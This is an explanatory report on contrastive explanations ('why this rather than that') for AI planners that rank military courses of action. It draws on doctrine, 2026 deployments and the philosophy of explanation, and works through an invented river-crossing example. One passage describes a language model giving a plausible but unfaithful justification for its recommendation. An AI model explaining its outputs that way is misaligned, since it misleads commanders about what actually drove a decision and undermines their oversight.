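# Contrastive explanations of AI military recommendations: why one course of action was preferred over the alternatives

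## Courses of action, staff recommendations and the AI systems that now make them

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". In military planning, a staff compares several possible plans for carrying out the same mission, called courses of action, before a commander chooses one. The contrastive question arises whenever the staff, or a computer program working for it, recommends one course of action over the others. A commander advised to take a bridge may want to know why the bridge was preferred to a ford, and what would have to be different for the ford to be the better choice.

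Armed forces now use AI for parts of this work. A planner is any system that produces or ranks courses of action, from a spreadsheet of weighted scores to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The central question is whether people can get a correct account from a planner of which assumptions, if changed, would change its recommendation.

### How a staff reaches a recommendation

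The US Army calls its procedure the military decisionmaking process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes it in *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders. After a mission arrives from a higher headquarters, the staff begins with mission analysis. Officers read the higher order, identify its stated and implied tasks, count their assets, study the enemy and the ground, and write down critical facts and assumptions. They also set the criteria for judging the options before any options exist. Marine Corps practice is similar. In Marine Corps University's teaching module *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names the criteria, including tempo, risk, logistics and likely friendly casualties, before the wargame starts.

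The staff then develops several courses of action and wargames each one, usually by talking it through over a map. One side acts, the other reacts, and the first responds. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Officers note strengths and weaknesses as they emerge and reject any plan that proves infeasible, unacceptable or unsuitable. The handbook forbids comparing the plans at this stage and warns officers against defending a plan because they wrote it.

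The staff then compares the courses of action, often with a decision matrix. The matrix has a row for each criterion and a column for each course of action. The staff scores each course of action on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight for the criterion's importance, and adds up the columns. Some versions use ranks instead of scores. In Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, the best course of action on a criterion gets the lowest number, so the lowest total is best.

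The weights alone can decide which plan the staff recommends. Captain Schropfer, in the Army Chemical Review (2016), gave an example with two plans and two criteria, in which each plan ranks first on one criterion and second on the other. Unweighted, they tie at 3. If the staff doubles the weight of the more important criterion, plan A wins with the lower total, 4 to 5. If it doubles the other one by mistake, plan B wins by the same margin.

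The process ends with a decision briefing, in which the staff presents the courses of action it considered, the advantages and disadvantages of each, its assumptions, the wargame results, and its recommendation. The commander may accept the recommendation, modify a course of action (in which case the staff wargames the new version), or reject them all and have the staff develop more. At the highest levels, a civilian leader may decide.

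The handbook's list of contents for this briefing includes "assumptions used", but not which of those assumptions the recommendation depends on, so a commander who wants to know has to ask. Under Army doctrine, the staff keeps checking its assumptions once an operation is under way, and when one fails, it may have to reframe the whole problem. But if nine of ten listed assumptions could be false without changing the choice of plan, the list is a poor guide to what the scouts should look at first.

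### A river crossing

This report uses an invented example throughout. A force must cross a river, and its staff has three courses of action: seize a bridge, wade a ford, or fly troops over in an air assault. The staff scores each on speed, protection (how well the plan shields the force from enemy fire) and supply. Higher scores are better.

| Criterion | Weight | Bridge | Ford | Air assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
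| Speed | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Protection | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Supply | 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.7** | **6.3** | **5.7** |

The bridge's total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7. The ford's is 6.3 and the air assault's is 5.7, so the staff recommends the bridge.

The crossing's protection score of 4 in the table depends on a judgement about the enemy. The crossing should score 5 if the enemy holds the bridge only lightly and 0 if the enemy holds it in strength. The staff believes there is an 80% chance that the bridge is lightly held, so the table gives the average weighted by probability, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

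In this report, an assumption is anything the recommendation takes as given. Examples are the 80% figure, the weight of 0.5 on speed, the goal of crossing this river at all, and the list of three options, which leaves out a pontoon bridge and could as easily include a weak alternative added for show. This definition is broader than the Army's, which separates assumptions from facts and would not normally count a weight as either. The broader definition is useful here because a wrong weight can mislead a commander as badly as a wrong report about the enemy.

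A flip condition is a change in one or more assumptions that would make the planner recommend a different course of action. For example, if a patrol reported that the enemy definitely held the bridge in strength, the bridge's protection score would drop from 4 to 0, its total would fall to 5.5, and the planner would recommend the ford instead. Many changes would not alter the recommendation. If more helicopters doubled the air assault's supply score from 2 to 4, its total would rise only to 6.1 and the bridge would still lead.

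### Where AI enters the process in 2026

Armed forces report using AI at nearly every stage, though the reports differ a good deal in what they measured.

Mission analysis is the stage with the most detailed public account. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which fourteen students did the analysis by hand while two others built language-model agents (models set up to carry out a task with some independence) on Palantir software. The large group needed about five hours and the pair two. The pair's briefing reached 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. These figures measure resemblance to the human staff's work more than quality, and they come from a single trial. The content of the agents'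 drafts is of more interest than the percentages, because one agent listed the facts and assumptions and another proposed the criteria for judging courses of action. A staff that adopts such drafts is basing its decision matrix on a language model's output, even if people fill in every score.

The most quoted result on developing courses of action comes from a US Air Force experiment near Nellis Air Force Base in September 2025, the third in a series called DASH. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs report, that software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. These figures compare the best tools with typical people. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine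 Staff* that the winning tool came from one vendor, which had cleaned and translated the data before the software began working on the problem, and that the exercise was a two-week sprint. A lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions".

Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, came to a different view. During an exercise in April 2026, his staff used language models heavily for mission analysis and writing orders, and issued a warning order in under half an hour. But they chose not to use them to develop courses of action. Bell said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", although he thought AI could help test plans people had made. The two reports may not conflict, because Bell was talking about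 language models, while the Air Force tools handled fuel, timing and routes, which other kinds of software do well. Henley does not say how each tool worked, however.

The Army is still trying language models for the task Bell kept from them. In July 2026 it tested COA-GPT, an experimental system for generating and comparing courses of action, at a large exercise in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds as an aim, and gives no test results.

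Wargaming is changing too. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a staff college experiment that used language models to analyse courses of action. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that 32 students tested courses of action in an AI-enabled wargame and completed nine full turns in one day. On 30 November, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform wargames in the coming years (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026).

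Some systems are no longer confined to research and teaching. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose software agents continuously scan intelligence and use it to generate options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stresses that commanders make every decision. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, gives the project a wide scope, starting with campaign planning. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official conceded that, as such agents spread across the department, tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. NATO's Maven Smart System, a platform that links command systems and can run various AI models, reached full technical operational capability on 22 June,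 according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). About 550 people have used it at the centre, M.L.R. Smith writes in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

Much of the public discussion concerns targeting, which involves choosing what to strike within a campaign rather than choosing between campaigns. Evidence about targeting is therefore of little use for judging how AI systems compare campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites reports that the US version of Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets during the war in Iran. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties in 2026 and found that the main obstacle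 was obtaining the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A planning system without access to those files has to rely on someone's assumptions about their contents.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". It draws on Thunderforge, a project that the company runs for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, attributes a 36% figure to tests by an unnamed defence research organisation, but applies it only to mission analysis, an early step in planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit expected Thunderforge to support campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. Faster mission analysis is useful, but the figure in *Media Monitor* does not measure time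 saved on those other tasks.

The official accounts of DASH, COA-GPT and Agent Network focus on how fast options arrive and, for DASH, how many would work. None mentions a way to find out why one option ranks above another.

### Four kinds of planner

How much anyone can learn about why one course of action was preferred over the others depends on the planning software. Four kinds are relevant here, and each could recommend the bridge.

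A **scoring model** is the decision matrix written as a program. An officer can see every score and weight, change any of them, and recalculate the totals to check whether the bridge still scores highest. The hard part is establishing where the numbers came from.

With **search over an explicit model**, people write down the facts of the situation, a goal, and the actions open to the force, including what each action requires and brings about. The program then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the facts to the goal using few resources. A user can delete a fact, forbid an action or require the plan to use the ford, then run the search again and compare the two plans.

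A **learned policy** is a function, usually a neural network, trained to return an action for each situation, often through millions of simulated battles with a reward for winning. It may contain no number representing the importance of speed. An officer can change the situation it is given and see whether the recommendation changes, but engineers would generally have to retrain it to change how much speed or any other goal affects its recommendations.

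A **language model** takes the situation as text and returns a recommendation as text. It is the easiest of the four to question, since a user can type "why not the ford?" and usually get an answer that reads well. But that answer is more generated text, and it may not match whatever produced the recommendation. Suppose the model cites the bridge's speed, but would have recommended the ford if the prompt had listed the ford first. Its explanation would be plausible but wrong. A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the planner's output. A scoring model's explanation is almost automatically faithful, because the sum it reports determines the recommendation. With a language model, someone has to test for faithfulness, for instance by changing the prompt and running the model again.

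Real systems may mix these kinds. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), from South Korean defence and university institutions, proposes a design that follows the doctrinal steps and uses a different technique for each. A language model extracts the mission and its tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Image and speech models process sensor data and reports. A generative model trained on enemy doctrine fills in unobserved enemy units, and the map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. A simulation then plays each friendly course of action against the enemy's most likely one, and the system recommends a plan based on its probability of success, expected losses and reliability. The paper presents only a design and leaves testing to future work.

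They reject a single end-to-end network that turns raw data directly into a recommendation, largely because officers could not see how it worked. They argue that when a plan is being chosen, the system must justify how it derived each predicted outcome, show in which phase of the operation a plan gained or lost its advantage, and point out what might need adjusting. A commander could then compare the bridge with the ford phase by phase, but would not necessarily learn of a flip condition. If the company guarding the bridge is one of the dashed symbols, the commander also needs to know whether the recommendation would still hold if that company turned out to be a battalion, and the proposed interface has no stated way to run that case.

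## What a question of the form "why this rather than that" asks

A commander who asks "why the bridge?" may want to know why the staff preferred it to the ford, or why the force should cross the river at all. Saying that the bridge is faster could answer only the first question.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

According to *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel concluded that we explain a state of affairs only "together with a definite space of alternatives to it". His example was the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton reportedly replied, "That's where the money is." That explains why he robbed banks rather than sweet shops, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything rather than living honestly.

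Bas van Fraassen, who made a similar argument at about the same time, called that set of alternatives the contrast class. On his account, a why-question asks why one member of the class is true in contrast to the others, and anyone who asks it assumes that the others are false. What happened or was chosen is now usually called the fact, and the alternative the foil. In "why the bridge rather than the ford?", the bridge is the fact and the ford is the foil.

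Some foils make no sense. In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa points out that nobody can explain why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia. Khalifa therefore requires that someone could reasonably have expected the foil in the circumstances. Eric Barnes proposed in 1994 that the fact and the foil must be possible end points of the same kind of causal process. Three plans scored by one staff for one mission easily pass both tests, so the difficulty in planning is usually finding out which sensible foil the person asking has in mind.

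The answer depends on the foil. The table below uses the scores from the river example to show how many weighted points the bridge gains or loses on each criterion against each alternative.

| Criterion | Bridge against ford | Bridge against air assault |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Protection | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| Supply | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| **Lead** | **+0.4** | **+1.0** |

The bridge ranks above the ford because it is faster, even though it is worse protected and harder to supply. It ranks above the air assault because it is better protected and easier to supply, even though flying is faster. Speed therefore explains the choice of the bridge over the ford but not over the air assault. If a planner prints a single list of the bridge's merits, the commander has to work out which of them mattered against each alternative.

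### What counts as an answer

David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, the whole branching network of events that led to it. Nobody could give all of it, so people use "rather than" to indicate which part they want. Lewis's rule is that the answer should give information about the causal history of the fact that would not also have belonged to the causal history of the foil, had the foil happened instead. He asked why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answered that Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped bring him there, but it would equally have helped bring him to the other cities, so it does not answer the question.

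Peter Lipton proposed a stricter rule, the Difference Condition, which Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) quote in full in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. Under this rule, an explanation of why P rather than Q must name a causal difference between P and not-Q, made up of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...". Lipton therefore looks for something present in one actual history and missing from another, whereas Lewis compares what happened with what would have happened.

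The standard test case is paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis and has no other cause. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, then his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, and both rules give that result. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis no longer explains the contrast. But it still caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's paresis if Jones had developed it, so it still counts as an answer under Lewis's rule, as Lipton points out in *Making a Difference*. The Difference Condition excludes it because Jones's history contains a corresponding event, his own syphilis.

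A defender of Lewis could reply that the case is unfair, since Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, while a force that can make only one crossing has to choose. Lipton answers that the same problem arises when only one option can be chosen. If Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, yet it would still satisfy Lewis's rule.

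The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose the ford scored 5 on supply, the same as the bridge. The bridge would still win, by 6.7 to 5.9. Its supply score would have contributed to its total but would not have contributed to a win for the ford, so it would qualify as an explanation under Lewis's rule. But a score that both plans share cannot have put one ahead of the other.

Choices between plans also reveal a gap in Lipton's condition. The weight of 0.5 on speed applies to both the bridge and the ford, so no corresponding event is missing from the ford's history, yet the weight is a large part of the reason the bridge won. With equal weights on the three criteria, the ford would lead by about 6.7 to 6.0. In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober makes the general objection using the example of Sutton, who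 robbed the bank rather than the sweet shop partly because he wanted as much money as possible and believed the bank had more. The same desire and belief explain why he robbed the bank and why he didn't rob the sweet shop. Lipton's condition fits cases with two separate histories, such as Smith's and Jones's, but misses causes that the alternatives share, which in a decision matrix include every weight.

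Lipton acknowledged other unresolved problems, including which absent events count as "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lavelle and colleagues call this the many absences problem. For example, milk goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, but nobody would blame her. Their solution is that the particular question, asked in its context, determines which absences count.

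Lipton also left open what to say when some differences favour one option and some favour the other, as they do between the bridge and the ford. "The bridge is faster" satisfies his condition but omits 1.6 points in the ford's favour. With a scoring model, arithmetic fills this gap by showing that a gain of 2.0 outweighs a loss of 1.6. Other kinds of planner may not provide numbers that can be compared this way.

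### Miller's pairs of causes

Miller turns Lipton's idea into a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. He starts from a structural model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables. A user can override a variable and recalculate everything that depends on it.

In this framework, the answer to "why P rather than Q?" consists of pairs of values. Each pair gives a variable's actual value, which helped cause the fact (P), and a different value that would help cause the foil (Q) in a hypothetical case. The answer omits variables that have the same value in both cases.

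Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from their features. If asked why it labelled a picture a bee rather than a fly, the program should return two pairs of differing features: a stinger where a fly has none, and four wings where a fly has two. It should leave out the six legs and five eyes that bees and flies share in the model, even though it needed those features to reach its answer. Removing only the stinger would leave a creature that matches nothing in the program's table, but also reducing the wings to two would change the label to "fly". Miller proves that, in general, making all the changes in a complete and consistent set of pairs makes the foil (here, "fly") true and the fact ("bee") false.

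In the river example, one such pair is an 80% chance that the enemy holds the bridge lightly and a chance of zero. Changing the first to the second switched the recommendation to the ford, so the pair contains a flip condition as well as a reason. Weights can also appear in pairs, which answers Sober's objection, but only if the model treats them as variables rather than as fixed.

Some foils are impossible under every setting of the model, so no pairs exist for them. Miller thinks the right response is then to explain that the foil is infeasible. A commander who asks why the planner did not send the force across in landing craft needs to be told that the force has none, and a comparison of speeds would only mislead.

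Miller also distinguishes counterfactual questions from bi-factual ones, which the 2018 paper calls "alternative" and "congruent" questions. In a counterfactual question, the alternative is only a possibility, as in "Why did the planner recommend the bridge rather than the ford on this occasion?" A bi-factual question compares two things that both happened, as in "Why did the planner recommend the bridge today when it recommended the ford yesterday?" The answer to this second question may lie in the inputs, or in the planner's rules if its vendor updated the software overnight.

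The question about Smith and Jones is bi-factual. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that it contains two questions, why Smith fell ill rather than staying healthy and why Jones stayed healthy rather than falling ill. We answer both by applying one generalisation about syphilis twice. But "Why the bridge rather than the ford?" is a single question, because whatever explains why the bridge was selected from the list also explains why the ford was rejected. If Gijsbers is right, the paresis case is a poor guide to choices between plans, though Lipton's case of the two invitations still counts against Lewis.

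Bi-factual questions appeal to engineers because both runs exist and can be compared line by line. But not every difference between two runs explains why their results differ. The blog post *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* gives the example of a friend who bought a house when the author did not. The friend has black shoes and the author has red ones, but that doesn't explain the purchase, because the friend would have bought the house even with red shoes. The friend's better-paid job does explain it, because the friend couldn't have bought the house without the money. Today's input file may be longer than yesterday's and may list the bridge first, but either difference explains the new recommendation only if undoing it makes the planner choose the ford again.

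### Whether all explanation is contrastive

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel held that every explanation has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. Their main evidence is that questions that don't state one are ambiguous. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of asking why a sample of copper burned green. The questioner may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned at all, or why this sample burned rather than another.

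Opponents such as Dennis Temple and John Carroll reply that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about the statement "P and not Q".

The river example shows why this reduction fails. The planner recommends exactly one of three plans, so "the bridge and not the ford" is true exactly when "the bridge" is, and so is "the bridge and not the air assault". If the reduction were correct, all three statements would call for the same explanation. But speed explains the preference for the bridge over the ford and counts against the bridge in the comparison with the air assault. Sober gives the general form of this argument, which applies whenever there are more than two mutually exclusive alternatives.

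Gijsbers adds an argument based on Lipton's example of a night at the theatre. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it does not explain why he went out. The contrastive question is easier to answer because the answerer can take for granted that he went to one of the two. Likewise, an explanation of why the bridge was preferred to the ford assumes the crossing and does not justify it.

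In Hitchcock's version of the reduction, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P, given that one of the two happened. Shan finds this the most promising attempt, but doubts that an explanation restricted in this way is still non-contrastive.

One objection to the claim that all explanation is contrastive is that someone might want to know why there is a green flame without having another colour in mind. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is "no green flame", but critics regard that as just a way to rescue the theory.

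Gijsbers later proposed a compromise, known as compatibilism, which holds that a contrastive explanation is one part of a complete explanation that would answer every possible contrast. On this view, the two camps disagree mostly about words. Shan objects that nobody ever gives a complete explanation, so the compromise leaves non-contrastive explanation without any real examples.

A staff does not have to settle this dispute over whether every explanation has a foil. The table above shows that the reasons for preferring the bridge depend on which alternative it is compared with, and compatibilists and contrastivists can both accept that. If the commander names no alternative, the planner has to guess one or ask.

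### Three readings of one question

The question "why the bridge rather than the ford?" is ambiguous even when the foil is fixed, because it can be about the plans, the planner or the commander.

**Why is the bridge better?** The answer concerns the river, the enemy and the mission. For example, the far bank at the ford might be deep mud that would trap the supply trucks. Whether that is true doesn't depend on what any computer calculated.

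An answer to "Why did the planner rank the bridge higher?" identifies what caused the planner to produce that ranking. For example, a data file may have given the depth of the ford as 3, meaning feet, and the planner may have read it as metres and treated the ford as impassable.

**Why did the commander choose the bridge?** The answer lies in the commander's own reasons. She may have ignored the planner and chosen the bridge because her battalion had rehearsed bridge assaults for months.

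All three answers could be true of the same decision. Only the second reading concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the answer reports what determined the planner's output. If the planner had no data on the mud, citing the mud would be an unfaithful account of the ranking, even though the mud would be an excellent reason to avoid the ford.

The readings are easy to confuse because people often ask "why?" as a challenge. Khalifa treats a request for a contrastive explanation as a kind of reproach, and a good answer as one that shows the speaker was entitled to the claim. On this view an explanation is close to a justification, which suits the question of why the bridge is better. A language model challenged with "why not the ford?" may well produce such a justification. If an officer then visits the ford and finds the mud, she has confirmed that the bridge is the better plan, but the error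 in the depth figure remains and may spoil the next recommendation.

Reading the question as one about the commander's choice matters most after something has gone wrong. Elzein (2019) notes that some philosophers argue we cannot hold people morally responsible for a choice unless we can explain why they made it rather than another. Investigators of a failed crossing would therefore want the commander's reasons as well as the planner's, and a log of the planner's calculations would not contain the commander's.

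### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation identifies what separates the fact from the foil, whereas a counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. The two often appear together, as in Miller's pairs, but a commander can receive one without the other.

"The bridge beat the ford because it is faster" is contrastive and specifies no change. It does not tell the commander how much of that speed the bridge could lose before the ford overtook it. (Its score could fall from 9 to just above 8.2.)

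Suppose the planner reports that it would recommend the air assault if armed escorts raised that plan's protection score from 1 to 5. This is a true flip condition, since the air assault would then total 6.9, but it gives no information about the ford to a commander who asked about it.

Lipton shows why the foil matters with the example of his car belching black smoke. Many of the causes on a complete list would also keep the engine running, so removing one might stop the smoke by stopping the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to lead him to the fault. Similarly, a planner would stop recommending the bridge under many conditions, including the cancellation of the whole operation. Asking why it recommended the bridge rather than the ford rules out most of them.

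Lipton thinks that a contrastive question usually contains a counterfactual one about what would have been different beforehand if, for example, the planner had recommended the ford. That question is vague, because many histories could have led to that recommendation. A specific foil makes it less vague by fixing which other outcome to consider and by holding constant whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

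To test a flip condition, someone changes an assumption, runs the planner again and checks whether the recommendation changes. The result is definite, at least when the planner always returns the same output for the same input. The same method can test a contrastive explanation. If the explanation given for preferring the bridge is speed, but the planner still recommends the bridge after someone makes the two plans equally fast, then speed did not decide the choice.

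### When chance picks the plan

Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, so a model may recommend the bridge on one run and the ford on the next. They build an answer piece by piece, computing probabilities for what could come next and usually drawing one of the candidates at random. This raises the question of whether anything can explain why the staff got the bridge rather than the ford.

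Lewis thought we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than the alternative. The event has a causal history that explains it, but that history would have been exactly the same if the other outcome had occurred, so it contains nothing to cite as the difference. He held that this is true however likely the outcome was. *The Explanation of Chance Events* (Percival 1999) describes the dilemma Lewis hoped to escape. If physicists are right that chance is everywhere, we seem forced either to give up many everyday explanations or to revise our idea of what chance is. Lewis's solution was to give up only the contrastive explanations.

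Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can explain them contrastively. Under Hitchcock's test, as Sober states it, a factor is relevant to why E happened rather than A if, given that one of the two happened, the factor changes the probability of E. Sober accepts that chance outcomes can have contrastive explanations but thinks this test is too weak. He requires that the explanation describe what caused E and prevented A, and that it make E more probable than A. On his account, neither a coin's fairness nor a bias towards tails can explain why it landed heads rather than tails.

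Suppose a model always recommends either the bridge or the ford, and recommends the bridge in 20% of runs. The staff adds a patrol report to the prompt, runs the model once and gets the bridge. Whether the report explains this result depends on how much it raised the probability of the bridge, and on which account of explanation is right.

| Does the report explain why the bridge rather than the ford? | Bridge rises from 20% to 40% | Bridge rises from 20% to 70% |
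|---|---|---|
| Lewis | No | No |
| Hitchcock | Yes | Yes |
| Sober | No | Yes |

Lewis has the stronger argument about the single run. The runs that recommended the ford had the same report in the prompt, so the report cannot be what distinguished this run from those. Hitchcock and Sober are right that the report made a difference, but it did so by changing the model's tendency to recommend the bridge. Staff can ask directly why the model recommends the bridge in 70% of runs rather than 20%. The report explains that difference without any appeal to luck.

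Most software gets its "random" numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a value called the seed. If engineers fix the seed and everything else about the computation, they get the same recommendation every time. Sober argues that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast among a set of outcomes, and a full description of this computation is such a theory. The planner recommended the bridge rather than the ford because the seed was one number rather than another. This explanation is correct, but it gives the commander no reason to prefer either crossing.

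Chance also complicates the testing of flip conditions. If a model recommends the bridge in 70% of runs and the ford in the rest, two runs on an identical prompt will disagree 42% of the time. If a staff changes one assumption, runs the model once more and gets a different recommendation, it may have found a flip condition, or the difference may be due to chance. To find out, the staff has to run the model many times with each assumption and compare how often it recommends each plan.

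## Which alternative the person has in mind

People rarely ask a contrastive question in full. A commander is more likely to ask "why the bridge?" than "why the bridge rather than the air assault?", and the planner then has to infer whether she is comparing the bridge with the air assault or with the ford. The bridge is preferred to each for different reasons, so a wrong guess gives her an answer she cannot use.

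### Expectation and surprise

Psychologists and philosophers mostly agree that the missing foil is what the person expected, or what normally happens. The philosopher Germund Hesslow, whose work Miller summarises, gave the example of a barn fire. Most people are satisfied to hear that someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed air and dry hay, but barns that don't burn down have those too, so only the cigarette distinguishes this barn from a normal one.

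The psychologist Denis Hilton developed a similar idea with Slugoski in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986). They proposed that people look for an abnormal condition and use three kinds of information to decide what is normal: how others behave in the same situation, how this person behaves in other situations, and how this person has behaved before. Each supplies a case to compare with. If every other brigade on the river has used a ford, the ford is the natural foil for "why the bridge?". *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) added that explanations are part of a conversation, so the ordinary rules of conversation limit what is worth mentioning.

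In two experiments, McGill and Klein (1993) found that people tend to compare an event with contrasting cases when nobody has suggested a cause. People who were asked to judge a possible cause were more inclined to ask whether the event would have happened without it. A commander may make the same shift during a briefing. She may first ask why the staff chose the bridge. Once someone mentions the 80% chance that the enemy holds it lightly, she may ask whether the staff would still choose it if that figure were wrong, which is a question about a flip condition.

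Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) concludes that people ask about events they find unexpected, so the fact is what they observed and the foil is what they expected. Many designers of AI systems have since adopted this conclusion. The review also cites a dissenting view from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil, because the person is curious and wants to follow the whole chain of causes. Other questions are tests, as when a teacher asks a pupil to explain something the teacher already knows. A general who asks "why the bridge?" may have expected the bridge and be checking whether the staff has done its work.

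Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why*, tested how people work out an unstated foil. They recruited 200 people online and gave each of them 15 short stories, made from five situations in three versions each. In one story, Sally opens a window. A quarter of the participants read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked what the questioner meant from three options, such as why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. The other participants answered one of three different questions about the same stories:

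- what could happen next, before they knew the ending;
- which alternative was closest to what happened;
- what could have happened instead, once they knew the ending.

Answers to the last question best predicted which foil people chose. Across all 45 options, those answers had a correlation of 0.82 with people's choices, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand.

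The gap between 0.82 and 0.58 suggests that the outcome changes the foil. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the ending, a reader might expect Frank to do something. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can infer that she wanted to cool the room, and would naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, a commander may come to a briefing expecting the staff to recommend the ford. When they recommend the bridge, she infers that they care most about speed and wonders why they didn't choose the air assault.

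However, the result is weaker than the correlation suggests. "What could have happened instead?" means nearly the same as "rather than what?", so the agreement between answers is not very surprising. The stories also had no real questioner, so the experiment measured what listeners assume a questioner means and could not show whether they are right.

### What people ask about plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, studied what people ask when a computer shows them a plan. Fifteen people with no background in planning watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat under various restrictions, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They watched each animation repeatedly and wrote down questions until they had no more to ask.

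They wrote 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of them (89.9%) as contrastive questions about a specific decision in the plan. The table groups their categories and adds an example of each from the river crossing.

| Form of question | River example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action used, rather than not used? | Why seize the bridge? | 75 |
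| Why this action rather than that one? | Why seize the bridge rather than wade the ford? | 35 |
| Why is this action not used? | Why not use the helicopters? | 17 |
| Why at this time rather than another? | Why cross at dawn rather than at night? | 14 |
| Why in this order rather than the reverse? | Why shell the far bank before crossing, not after? | 10 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | How does the planner work? | 17 |

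Other researchers often cite this study as evidence that people ask contrastive questions, but the figure of 90% depends heavily on how the team sorted the questions. If a participant asked why the plan included an action and mentioned no alternative, the team supplied "rather than not being used" and counted the question as contrastive. It also regarded the six "why" questions about other matters, such as the animation software, as contrastive. Under these rules, practically any question beginning with "why" is contrastive. The team observed that people ask "why" about plans, but the conclusion that these questions are contrastive comes from the theory that every why-question has a foil.

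Only 35 questions (21%) contrasted one action with another. For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. The 17 questions about missing actions also show something the person expected. Adding those and every question about timing and order brings the count to 76, still less than half of all questions. The sample was also small, with about 11 questions from each person, so a few people who tend to ask "why" could have shifted the totals.

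The experimenters' instructions probably do not explain the preference for "why". They accepted any question about the first animation, and 65 of the 67 they received were "why" questions. They limited questions to decisions or actions in the plan only for the second and third animations. The setting may matter more. Krarup and colleagues mention a study of people assessing an AI player in the video game StarCraft, where over 70% of questions were "what" questions, largely because the game hides information from the players. Commanders in war also have incomplete information, so they may first need to know what the planner believes about the enemy.

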